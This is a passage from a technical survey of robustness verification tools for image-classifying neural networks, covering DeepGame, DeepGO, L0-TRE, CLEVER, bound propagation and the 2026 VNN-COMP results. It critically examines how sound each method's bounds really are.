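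For the lower bound on feature robustness, Wu and colleagues use *alpha-beta pruning*, a technique best known from chess programs. It skips branches of the game tree that cannot affect the result. For example, suppose the program has found that the attacker needs 3 pixels if the opponent picks feature A. It then examines feature B and finds an adversarial example at 2 pixels. The opponent will not choose B, since A makes the attacker change more pixels, so the program can ignore everything else the attacker might do in B.

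Pruning saves time, but the tree for a real image is still too large to search completely. If the program stops at a certain depth, it can count only the distance covered so far in each unfinished game. Later steps can only add to that distance, so the result is a lower bound on the value of the game. Like the A* result, this bound applies to the grid.

A single adversarial example is enough for an upper bound on the MSR, but an upper bound on feature robustness requires an adversarial example in every feature, all within the stated distance. This is because the opponent could pick any of the features. In the four-feature image, a three-pixel example in the first feature does not show that the feature robustness is at most 3. A lower bound on feature robustness only requires a proof that one feature is safe, whereas a lower bound on the MSR has to cover changes to all the pixels together.

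### Dividing an image into features

The partition can be based on the network's responses or on the image alone. The *saliency* method uses the network's responses. It alters each pixel in turn, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and ranks the pixels by their influence. It then divides the ranking into a chosen number of groups of about equal size, from most to least influential. The pixels in a group can be scattered across the image. Wu calls this method grey-box because it needs the network's outputs but not its weights.

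A *superpixel* is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Dividing an image into superpixels keeps visible regions together, so a feature may correspond to part of the sky, a tree or an animal. DeepGame can also build its features around SIFT keypoints, as SafeCV did.

The partition does not affect the MSR, because the cooperating players can choose any combination of features and so reach any pixel. Zhang notes that DeepGame's A* search gives the same result whatever the features. The partition only guides the search for the upper bound. In Zhang's tests on traffic signs, the saliency and SIFT methods found the closer adversarial example about equally often, and the number of features had no consistent effect.

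Feature robustness, however, can change completely with the partition. The saliency method puts the least influential pixels in the last group. For an MNIST digit, these might be pixels in the corners, where even large changes hardly affect the output. The opponent can pick that group, which makes the feature robustness high. If each group had its share of influential pixels, the same network could have a much lower value on the same image. Two networks should therefore be compared by feature robustness only under the same partition, but the saliency method generally produces a different one for each network.

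### The bounds on real images

In experiments first published in 2018, Wu and colleagues ran both searches on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset. For one MNIST digit, the L2 upper bound was 2.84, about 237 times the lower bound of 0.012.

Turning eight black pixels white gives an L2 distance of about 2.84, and changing one pixel by three of its 255 grey levels gives about 0.012. The upper bound is valid for the true radius because it comes from an adversarial example. The lower bound applies at best to the grid, and subtracting 14τ from it leaves a positive number only if τ is below about 0.00086.

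If the step was 0.01, the value Zhang later used for A*, then 14τ is 0.14, more than ten times the bound. At most 1,568 grid images would be within 0.012 of the digit, each with one pixel changed by one step, whereas more than 10²⁰ stored 8-bit images are within that distance. The search could quickly show that the grid images are safe, but without a suitable Lipschitz constant, that would not show whether the others are.

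Zhang reports that DeepGame computes its A* heuristic from the margin and τ instead of from a Lipschitz constant. The heuristic is admissible if τ is small enough for the network, but checking this requires knowing the constant. Zhang did not have the constant for the project's networks and warns that the A* results "may not be real lower bounds".

For a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.48 and an upper bound of 1.75. This interval is much narrower, but it is for feature robustness, so the lower bound requires only one feature to be robust. The 0.48 is not a lower bound on the image's MSR, because an attacker who can change pixels in several features at once may need a much smaller change. The upper bound would carry over to the MSR, since an attacker who can change any pixels never needs a larger change than one restricted to a single feature.

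Wu and colleagues also tested how the method scales by letting the searches alter between 2 and 10 features of an image. The gap between the bounds widened as the number of features increased. An attacker who can alter more features has more options, so the true radius can only fall or stay the same. A* also has to rule out more images at every distance, so the lower bound rises more slowly.

Zhang found that an A* iteration takes seconds at the start but can take hours deeper in the tree, because the list of unexplored images grows exponentially. An iteration of the tree search took from a few seconds to a few minutes, depending on how soon its simulated games reached an adversarial example.

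Some of the computation in the A* search was avoidable. The first version of the program treated an image as new each time it reached that image by a different route. An image with ten changed pixels, one step each, can be reached by 10! routes, or about 3.6 million. Zhang made the program recognise images it had already reached, which is safe because an image's distance from the original image does not depend on the route. With the same 30-minute limit, this raised the lower bounds for several randomly chosen images, but they were still orders of magnitude below the upper bounds.

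Zhang then used DeepGame to compare three traffic-sign networks on 43 images, one from each class. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other two also had attention mechanisms, which give some parts of an image more weight than others. The tree search found adversarial examples for all three networks on 41 of the 43 images. The network with self-attention had the lowest upper bound on 49% of the images, compared with 22% for the ordinary network, which suggests that it was the least robust. But the two were almost level on lower bounds, with the ordinary network having the highest on 39% of the images and the self-attention network on 38%. The intervals between the lower and upper bounds were too wide to establish which network was more robust.

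Zhang's two searches also used different grids, with τ = 1 for the upper bound and τ = 0.01 for the lower. A step of 1 turns a pixel fully black or white, which helps the tree search find adversarial examples quickly. But even if both searches finished, their bounds might not meet, because the nearest adversarial example on the coarse grid can be much farther away than the nearest on the fine grid.

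### Six tools compared on changed pixels

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepGame with five other tools by how few pixels each had to change. They trained one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network and ran every tool on the same networks and images, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 of each test set. This avoided the main weakness of the SafeCV comparison, which had borrowed its figures for the other attacks. The table gives the average number of changed pixels on MNIST and the running time as a multiple of L0-TRE's.

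| Tool | Changed pixels, MNIST | Time relative to L0-TRE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 23 |
| CW | 7.07 | 100 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 1 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 1,050 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 73 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 18 |

On MNIST, DeepGame found the closest adversarial examples, changing 14% fewer pixels on average than CW. L0-TRE changed 53% more pixels than CW and 78% more than DeepGame, though Wu's thesis describes it as comparable to both. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE did best, changing 2.62 pixels on average.

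These figures are only upper bounds. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues ran A* with an inadmissible heuristic, which can overestimate the remaining distance. This favours images that already seem close to a class change, so the search finds adversarial examples sooner, but the first one it finds may not be the nearest, even on the grid. In L0, they use the method only to find adversarial examples.

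The settings may also have helped DeepGame. Wu and colleagues set τ to 1 and limited the search to 30 changed pixels. The large step doesn't increase the L0 distance, which ignores the size of each change. The limit could matter more, since SafeCV's average is close to 30 and JSMA's is above it. If DeepGame failed on some images and its average leaves them out, it was averaged over an easier set.

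SafeCV, CW and JSMA rank in the same order on MNIST as in the SafeCV paper, but SafeCV's average is almost twice as high here, JSMA's is also much higher, and CW's is lower. These averages depend heavily on the network, the images and the time allowed, so a tool's average from one comparison cannot be used as a benchmark in another.

The running times are less reliable than the distances. Most of the multiples in the table come from Wu's thesis, which gives 357 for SafeCV, but the times that Wu and colleagues published give a multiple of about 73. The tools also ran on different hardware and software. Wu lists two processors and two graphics cards, and some programs were written in TensorFlow and others in MATLAB. Moving L0-TRE from a processor to a graphics card made it 38 times faster on MNIST, which is a larger factor than the one between L0-TRE and DeepGame in the table.

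## Varying a few inputs, counting changed pixels, and video: DeepGO, L0-TRE and later work

DeepGame's lower bounds stayed low partly because its attacker may change every pixel. Two other tools from 2018 restrict the attacker more. DeepGO lets a few chosen inputs vary freely and fixes the rest. L0-TRE lets the attacker change any pixels, but only a limited number of them. A search can cover these smaller sets of images much more thoroughly. Both tools still test only some of the images and rely on a Lipschitz constant to cover the rest.

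### Safety as an optimisation problem

Suppose the network assigns an image to class j. For an altered image x, let w(x) be the lead of class j over its closest rival:

w(x) = c_j(x) − max c_i(x), over all classes i other than j

Here c_i(x) is the network's confidence in class i. If the lowest lead in a region is positive, the network assigns class j to every image in the region. Proving safety therefore means finding the global minimum of w, or at least showing that it is above zero. Ruan and colleagues instead look for the global maximum of a rival class's lead over class j, which must not be positive. Their method works for any Lipschitz continuous function of the network's outputs, so DeepGO can also compute the highest and lowest confidence a class reaches in the region. They call this *reachability analysis*.

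DeepGO finds the optimum only to within a tolerance ε. Ruan and colleagues give the resulting error in the safety decision as 2ε, so a minimum lead smaller than 2ε is inconclusive. Their printed formula also compares class j with itself, so its maximum is never below zero, which leaves no margin for the error even when a region is safe. Leaving out that comparison, as above, fixes this.

### The saw-tooth search for one input

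Suppose only one input value x may change, and the lead changes by at most K per unit of x. Once the network has been run at a point y, the lead at every other point satisfies

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|

The right-hand side forms a tent with its peak at the tested point. The tents of all the tested points together form a saw-tooth line that never rises above w. Between two neighbouring tested points p and q, the lowest point of this line is at

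x* = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

and its height is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2

DeepGO starts by testing the two ends of the range. It then repeatedly picks the interval with the lowest z and tests its x*, which splits the interval in two. The lowest z is a lower bound on the minimum lead, and the lowest lead found so far is an upper bound. The search stops when these bounds differ by at most ε.

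For example, let one pixel range from 0 to 1, with the lead w(x) = 0.3 + (x − 0.7)². Its steepest slope is 1.4, so K = 2 is a valid constant.

| Tested x | Lead | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.79 and 0.39 | −0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.42 | 0.378 | −0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.78 | 0.306 | 0.128 | 0.306 |

After five runs of the network, the lower bound is positive, so no value of this pixel changes the class. Further runs would bring both bounds closer to the true minimum of 0.3, but they are not needed to prove safety.

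### Nesting the search for several inputs

With two free inputs, DeepGO runs an outer search over the first. For each value that the outer search tests, an inner search finds the lowest lead over all values of the second. A third input adds another level, and so on:

min w(x₁, …, xₙ) = min over x₁ of ( min over x₂ of ( … min over xₙ of w ) )

If every search takes five tests, varying two inputs takes 25 runs of the network and varying eight takes 390,625, but many functions need more than five tests per search. Where the lead is almost flat, neighbouring test points can be at most about 2ε/K apart. With K = 10 and ε = 0.05, one input needs about 100 tests and eight need about 10¹⁶. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that keeps all the inner searches open at once and always continues the most promising one.

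The errors add up too, because each inner search returns its minimum only to within a tolerance. Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error grows linearly with the number of levels. With eight levels and a tolerance of 0.05 at each, the final result could be off by 0.4.

In DeepGO, the number of neurons affects only how long each run of the network takes, so the method can handle much larger networks than a solver that has to represent every neuron, as long as few inputs vary.

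### The comparison with Reluplex and SHERLOCK

In 2018, Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool that computes output ranges by alternating local search with mixed-integer programming. The task was to find the output ranges of six small networks, each with one output and two inputs between 0 and 10.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
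| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average across the six networks, which Ruan and colleagues describe as 36 times faster than SHERLOCK and nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex. Most of the difference from SHERLOCK comes from the last two networks. On the other four, DeepGO was only about twice as fast. The Reluplex figure compares DeepGO's average on all six networks with Reluplex's average on the two it finished. On those two, DeepGO was about 680 times faster.

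Ruan and colleagues ran only DeepGO, on a laptop, and copied the other running times from the SHERLOCK paper, which used a 23-core workstation. They trained their own six networks on that paper's data, so the weights may differ from those that SHERLOCK and Reluplex analysed. The task also suits DeepGO very well, since a nested search over two inputs has only two levels.

### Eight pixels of a digit

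For their main experiment, Ruan and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 14 × 14 pixels and trained seven networks with 5 to 19 layers. They chose 20 images and picked four groups of eight pixels by hand. DeepGO then let the eight pixels in one group take any value from 0 to 1 and kept the other 188 fixed.

One network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a 0. DeepGO found that changing one group of pixels could lower its confidence to 74.36% at worst. The other classes then share at most 25.64%, so the network still classifies the image as a 0. For an image of a 9, one network's confidence never fell below 94.2%, while another's fell to 1.8%, and it classified the altered image as an 8. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and group of pixels.

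A "safe" verdict covers only the eight chosen pixels. Changing any other pixel might alter the class, so the verdict does not give a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. The verdict also depends on how the tolerance works. If the 0.05 used in these experiments applied at each of the eight levels, the total error could reach 0.4, and a reported minimum of 74% would not rule out a change of class.

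Ruan and colleagues also rank networks by the width of the confidence range, which they call the *reachability diameter*, and treat networks with a narrower range as more robust. But a network with a narrower range can be less safe. For example, the class never changes if confidence ranges from 60% to 100%, but it may change if confidence ranges from 45% to 55%.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from the samples

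Everything so far assumes a valid K. A constant computed from the layer weights is usually far too large, which makes the search very slow. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose to estimate K during the search. Their rule multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points by a factor η greater than 1:

K = η · max |w(y_j) − w(y_{j−1})| / |y_j − y_{j−1}|

The slope between two points can never exceed the true constant, so the factor η has to make up any difference. Suppose the lead falls steadily from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.4 at x = 1, except for a dip between 0.2 and 0.4 that reaches −0.1 at x = 0.3. The dip makes the true constant 5.8, but the slope between the two ends is only 0.1, so η = 1.5 gives K = 0.15. DeepGO next tests x = 0.833, where the lead is 0.417. The bounds on the minimum lead are now 0.396 and 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops and reports a safe region,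 although the network misclassifies the image at x = 0.3.

Ruan and colleagues argue that the rule does not affect convergence, because in the limit the steepest sampled slope approaches the steepest true slope, and η then raises the estimate above it. This would be correct if the tested points eventually filled the whole range, but the search uses K to decide where to test. In the example, even with no tolerance, it would go on to test 0.694 and then only points above 0.833, where the saw-tooth line is lowest, so it would never reach the dip.

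Lera and Sergeyev (2013) show in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions* that a search using a rule of this kind converges to the global minimum if the estimate is eventually at least as large as the true constant in the interval containing that minimum. Otherwise, the search may settle on a local minimum. For every function some factor is large enough, but nobody knows it in advance. In the example, η = 58 would be enough. *Deterministic approaches for solving practical black-box global optimization problems* (2015) likewise warns that unjustified use of local slope information can lose the global solution.

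Lera and Sergeyev also keep the estimate above a small positive number, which DeepGO's formula does not do. If the lead is the same at both ends of the range, the formula gives K = 0. The upper and lower bounds are then equal from the start, however much the lead varies between the ends.

The rule often works well in ordinary optimisation. On 20 standard test functions, Lera and Sergeyev found every global minimum with a factor of only 1.1. At the coarser of two accuracies, this took 242 tests on average, compared with 315 for the method that used the true constant. But they chose the factor so that the search would succeed on all 20 functions, which they could check because they knew the minima, and someone verifying a network does not.

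### The dispute over CLEVER

The best-known argument about estimating Lipschitz constants by sampling concerned CLEVER, a score that estimates the constant from gradients at random points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit, so an 8-bit image loses almost nothing. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at almost every randomly sampled point, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and therefore extremely robust. CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, which a staircase is not, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very short, steep ramps. These satisfy the condition,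 but random sampling will almost always miss them. Rounding inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect without any warning to the user.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied within months in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the staircase were not there. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. Against the runner-up class, the average L2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. They conclude that computing gradients this way remedies the concerns.

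It does remedy the staircase as long as the user knows it is there, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The objection that an estimate is not a bound still stands. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, measured how much this matters by computing exact constants for small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, within an L∞ distance of 0.1, and comparing them with the results of faster methods. The last column shows the effect on a safe radius obtained by dividing the lead by the constant.

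| Method | Proven upper limit? | Error in the constant | Radius, relative to the exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | no | −42% | 1.72 |
| CLEVER | no | −37% | 1.59 |
| Linear relaxation of the exact method | yes | +39% | 0.72 |
| FastLip | yes | +63% | 0.61 |
| Product of the layers' constants | yes | +213% | 0.32 |

CLEVER underestimated the Lipschitz constant by more than a third, even though these networks contained no staircase. The resulting radius is 1.59 times the one the exact constant gives. It may still be safe, since even the exact constant gives only a lower bound on the MSR, but this is unproven. CLEVER was also no faster than the sound alternatives, taking about 20 seconds where FastLip took 0.002. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) derives proven local bounds for two larger networks,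 AlexNet and VGG-16.

DeepGO's rule uses slopes between separate points instead of the gradients CLEVER uses, so a staircase function with fine steps would not appear constant. Either method can still give a wrong result if the function has a narrow dip between two tested points.

### Why the L0 distance needs its own method

L0-TRE limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The images that differ from the original in at most t pixels form a set of t-dimensional cubes, one for each choice of t pixels, rather than a solid ball. An MNIST digit has 784 such choices for one pixel, 306,936 for two and about 80 million for three.

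Many standard attacks also don't work with L0, because it changes in whole-number steps and so has no useful gradient. In their L0 work, Ruan and colleagues argue that it still deserves attention, because changing a few pixels is arguably easier than changing nearly all of them for an attacker who can only query the network. They also cite an experiment with 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images with up to 5.6% of the pixels distorted, which is 44 pixels of an MNIST digit.

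### Bounds from subsets of pixels

L0-TRE starts with t = 1 and goes through every set of t pixels. For each set, it tries every combination of a few values per pixel and records the largest drop in the network's confidence in the original class. Ruan and colleagues call this drop the *subspace sensitivity*. The tool gets most of its speed from processing all the altered images in one batch on a graphics card.

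L0-TRE then ranks the sets by sensitivity and uses the ranking for both bounds.

- For the lower bound, it takes the image with the largest fall and checks its class. If the class is unchanged, the lower bound becomes t, and the search can move on to sets of t + 1 pixels. If the class has changed, the maximum number of safe changes is t − 1.
- For the upper bound, it applies the changes from the top-ranked set, adds those from the next set, and continues until the class changes. It then removes every change that turns out to be unnecessary.

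The lower bound can be wrong when there are three or more classes, because the change that most reduces confidence in the current class doesn't always change the class. Suppose the confidences in A, B and C are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Changing one pixel can make them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, which leaves the class as A. Changing another can make them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, which makes the class B. L0-TRE checks only the first pixel, because A's confidence falls further there, and so wrongly treats all one-pixel changes as safe.

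The published proof assumes that if any set of t pixels can change the class, the top-ranked set does too, which is true for two classes but not for ten. Checking the class of each of these images would repair this and take almost no extra time, since the network has already been run on all of them. Even without the repair, the conclusion holds for the tested images if the lowest confidence stays above 0.5, because no other class can then have a higher confidence.

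Another gap is that L0-TRE tests only some of the values a pixel can take. In the experiments, it spaced these values 0.25 to 0.5 apart, or about two to four values per pixel. Ruan and colleagues prove that the error from this spacing is at most the Lipschitz constant times half the spacing, measured in the chosen norm. For example, if black is 0, white is 1, and the confidence can change at a rate of up to 4 per unit of pixel value, a spacing of 0.25 allows an error of up to 0.5. The theorem that the lower bound is safe does not account for this error.

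### Averaging over a test set

Ruan and colleagues call the average radius over a test set *global robustness*. Averaging the images' lower bounds gives a lower bound on global robustness, and averaging their upper bounds gives an upper bound. These bounds apply only to the tested images. For other images from the same source, the average is a statistical estimate with sampling error. The average can also hide fragile images. A network with a radius of 3 pixels on every image has the same average as one with a radius of 1 on half of them and 5 on the rest.

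In their first case study, Ruan and colleagues evaluated a small network on 5,300 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. After trying only single pixels, which took less than 0.1 seconds per image, L0-TRE estimated the average radius at 1.97 pixels. Trying pairs and triples as well raised the estimate to 2.1 pixels. For one image chosen as a hard case, the uncertainty fell from 26 pixels to 1 after L0-TRE tried pairs. For a larger network, they tried nothing beyond pairs on 2,400 full-size digits, and the bounds were tight for most images. All these lower bounds have the weaknesses described above.

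### Architecture, test coverage and ImageNet

L0-TRE can also rank architectures. Ruan and colleagues trained seven MNIST networks and estimated the average radius of each on 1,000 images. The deepest network had the highest test accuracy, 99.41%, but was less robust than the simplest, whose accuracy was 97.75%. An extra convolutional layer was associated with lower robustness. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer, was associated with higher robustness in one comparison.

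These differences are between individual trained networks, so some may be due to chance in training. The DeepGO experiments also suggest a different ranking. They used seven MNIST networks with the same names and a similar range of depths. DNN-6 was the safest and DNN-1 and DNN-3 were among the less safe, whereas in the L0-TRE experiments DNN-1 and DNN-3 were more robust than DNN-6. The two sets of experiments used different image sizes and different measures, and an architecture that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. DeepGO measured the effect of changing eight chosen pixels, while L0-TRE measured how few pixels, anywhere in the image, had to change to alter the classification.

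With a small change, L0-TRE can also generate test inputs. It searches for the nearest image that activates a neuron no earlier test has activated, instead of the nearest image with a different class. The resulting tests activated 98.95% of the hidden neurons in an MNIST network and 98.63% in a CIFAR-10 network. DeepConcolic, another test generator, reached 97.60% and 84.98%, and DeepXplore reached between 78% and 83%. High coverage means that the tests exercise most of the network, but it doesn't show that the network is robust.

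The study's largest networks were five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Ruan and colleagues tested them on 20 photographs and discuss one in detail. They give a robustness of 2 pixels for AlexNet and 15 for VGG-16, which they call the most robust of the five. The 15 is the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound. L0-TRE tried changing only single pixels here, so the lower bound could not exceed 1. With a lower bound of 1, the upper bound must be 29, and the true radius could be anywhere in between. The AlexNet result is more informative, because the attack found a two-pixel adversarial example and the search found no one-pixel example.

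### Video and optical flow

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) extended the DeepGame approach to video in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. Their network classified clips of human actions from the UCF101 video dataset. It combined VGG16, which analyses single frames, with a recurrent network that follows changes over time.

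The work on video measures changes to the *optical flow*, the estimated movement of each pixel from one frame to the next, rather than changes to the pixels themselves. In its two-player game, player I picks the flow between two frames, and player II picks which parts of that flow to change. A gradient-based search computes an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, and A* computes a lower bound.

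After 1,000 rounds of A*, the L2 upper bound for a video of a hammer throw was 5,670.31, which is 107 times the lower bound of 52.95. Computing the gradients for the upper bound took about 30 minutes per frame, and a single update of the lower bound could take hours once the search tree had grown.

Wu and Kwiatkowska describe every change below the lower bound as safe, including those between grid points. But as with DeepGame, A* tests only the grid points, so the bound has to shrink by half the diagonal of a grid cell to cover the changes between them. For the flow between just two 224 × 224 frames, half the diagonal is 112τ in L2, where τ is the grid step, so a bound of 52.95 stays positive only if τ is below about 0.47.

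A radius in optical flow is also hard to interpret. Wu and Kwiatkowska leave open how distance between flows relates to distance between videos, a relation that depends on the method used to extract the flow. They observe that brightening a frame hardly changes its flow. Two videos can therefore be very close in flow and far apart in pixels, and a safe radius in flow does not cover every video with a similar flow. They computed a separate bound for brightness, which reached 548.68 after ten rounds but covers only uniform brightening of whole frames.

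### A model-agnostic successor to DeepGO

Ruan and Huang later extended DeepGO with colleagues at Exeter and Liverpool. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) present DeepAgn, which needs the network's confidences but not its weights. They unroll the loop in a recurrent network into a series of ordinary layers to prove that such networks are Lipschitz continuous for inputs of bounded length. DeepAgn can therefore handle recurrent and mixed networks as well as image classifiers. It also uses a binary search over the size of the region to turn DeepGO's yes-or-no answers into an estimate of the safe radius.

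Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAgn with POPQORN, which computes lower bounds for recurrent networks from their weights. For one network that reads MNIST digits in seven pieces, the average radius was 0.52 with DeepAgn and 0.02 with POPQORN, while an attack found adversarial examples at 0.84. They take the larger radius as a sign of greater accuracy. POPQORN's bounds may well be far too low, but DeepAgn still estimates K from sampled slopes, and underestimating K also makes the radius larger. A radius below the attack's distance may be safe, but the comparison does not prove that it is.

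In the paper's own tests, DeepAgn returned a false safe radius when K was fixed at 0.1. It returned the correct radius when K was 1 or more, but higher values took longer. The running time also grew exponentially with the number of free pixels. The larger demonstrations allowed only seven of the 8,000 values in a one-second sound recording to change, and only six pixels in images of printed words.

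Queries alone cannot establish a valid K, because the output might always have a narrow dip between the tested points. DeepAgn's guarantee therefore needs a constant from another source. Someone with the weights can compute and supply a valid one, which makes the result a proof for the inputs that were allowed to vary. The search then takes longer, and it may not finish if the constant is as loose as a product over many layers.

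## Choosing a method: computing cost then, and verifiers now

Most of the Oxford tools run the network on many images and rely on a Lipschitz constant to cover the images they don't test. Most current verifiers calculate directly with the network's weights. The two approaches become slow for different reasons, so the better choice depends on the network, the permitted changes to the image and how much the tester knows.

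### What makes each Oxford tool slow

| Tool | Larger network | More varied inputs | Larger radius | Finer step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | more layers to search, slower solving in Z3 | exponential, or linear in the number of features if they are independent | more steps per dimension | more steps per dimension |
| SafeCV | slower runs | more branches at each move | deeper tree | no effect in the experiments, which used only extreme pixel values |
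| DeepGame | slower runs | exponential | more grid images | more grid images |
| DeepGO | slower runs | exponential | more tests per input | more tests per input (for a smaller tolerance) |
| L0-TRE | slower runs | more sets of pixels | exponential in the number of changed pixels | more values per pixel |

Even for tools other than DLV, a larger network can make a proof harder as well as making each run take longer. A Lipschitz constant computed from the weights is usually larger for a deeper network, so a proof that uses it requires a finer grid or more tests.

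Wu and colleagues describe DeepGame's running time as polynomial in d/τ, the radius divided by the grid step, and exponential in the number of inputs. In L∞, each of the n inputs can take about 2d/τ + 1 values, so the grid has up to (2d/τ + 1)ⁿ images, which is a polynomial in d/τ of degree n. Even a radius of one step gives up to 3ⁿ images, which is about 10³⁷⁴ for an MNIST digit and 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ for a colour photograph with 150,528 input values.

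The numbers are smaller in L1, which limits the sum of all the changes. A limit of three steps in total allows about 640 million images for a digit and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for a photograph. A complete search of the digit's neighbourhood is therefore possible, but only for a very small radius.

### Running on VGG16 and verifying VGG16

Verifying VGG16 means proving that it assigns the same class to every image in a stated neighbourhood. A tool that only runs the network can be used on VGG16, or any other network that fits in memory, without proving this. For example, a program could change random pixels and check whether the class changes.

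DLV, SafeCV and L0-TRE all found adversarial examples for VGG16, but none of them proved robustness even to a change in any single pixel. Exhaustive testing could prove this in principle, but each of the 50,176 pixels can take 256³ colours, which makes about 8.4 × 10¹¹ images. At 1,000 images per second, testing them all would take about 27 years for a single photograph.

### Exact encodings of the network

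If we knew whether each ReLU unit was on (its input positive) or off, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and finding its lowest value would be easy. But if k units can be either on or off within the neighbourhood, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations. Exact methods search these combinations instead of images.

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the link between each unit's input and output. It then repairs the units whose input and output values violate that link. If a unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.

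Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, set out the encoding for a unit with input t and output y:

t = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z

The constants must be large enough for t to lie between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z = 0, then s = 0 and y = t, so the unit is on. If z = 1, then y = 0 and the unit is off.

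These constants have a large effect on speed, because a solver usually starts by letting z take fractional values, which gives a quick but rough bound. Suppose t lies between −2 and 3. At t = 0 the true output is 0, but a fractional z allows outputs up to 1.2. If the range is instead −100 to 100, a fractional z allows outputs up to 50 at t = 0, and the solver has to examine many more cases. Programs therefore try to compute a narrow range for each unit first.

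### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation is faster but less exact. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each ReLU unit between two straight lines. If t can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN substitutes these lines into the network one layer at a time, from the output back to the image. The result is a linear function of the image that is never higher than the current class's lead over a rival. The dual-norm rule from the first section then gives the lowest value of this function in the ball. If it is positive for every rival, the ball is safe.

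For example, let x be the change to one input, between −1 and 1, and let the lead be 0.4 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.5x). The true minimum is 0.4, so the region is safe. The methods give these lower bounds:

- Treating the two units as independent intervals gives −0.6.
- Straight lines give −1.1 if the second unit's lower line has α = 1, and −0.6 if it has α = 0.
- The best choice, α = 1/3, gives −0.1.
- Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 gives 0.4 in both halves, which proves safety.

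A successor called α-CROWN chooses the slopes by optimisation. The last step in the example is *branch and bound*, the basis of most modern verifiers according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). If the bounds don't settle a case, the verifier picks an undecided unit and splits the case in two, one with the unit on and one with it off. It discards a case once the bounds rule out a class change there, and stops when it finds an adversarial example. If it discards every case, the neighbourhood is safe.

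The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Its developers describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The β part builds the on-or-off decisions into the bound calculation, so the verifier can process many cases quickly on a graphics card. The verifier also adds constraints, called cutting planes, to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can use mixed-integer programming with limits from α-CROWN.

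| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCV | the network's outputs | an adversarial example, or no result |
| DeepGame, DeepGO | outputs and a valid Lipschitz constant | bounds, for the inputs that may vary |
| Reluplex, mixed-integer programming | all weights, and layers made of linear pieces | an adversarial example or a proof, given enough time |
| Bound propagation alone | all weights, and a bounding rule for each type of layer | a proof, or "unknown" |
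| Bound propagation with branch and bound | the same | an adversarial example, a proof, or a timeout |

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

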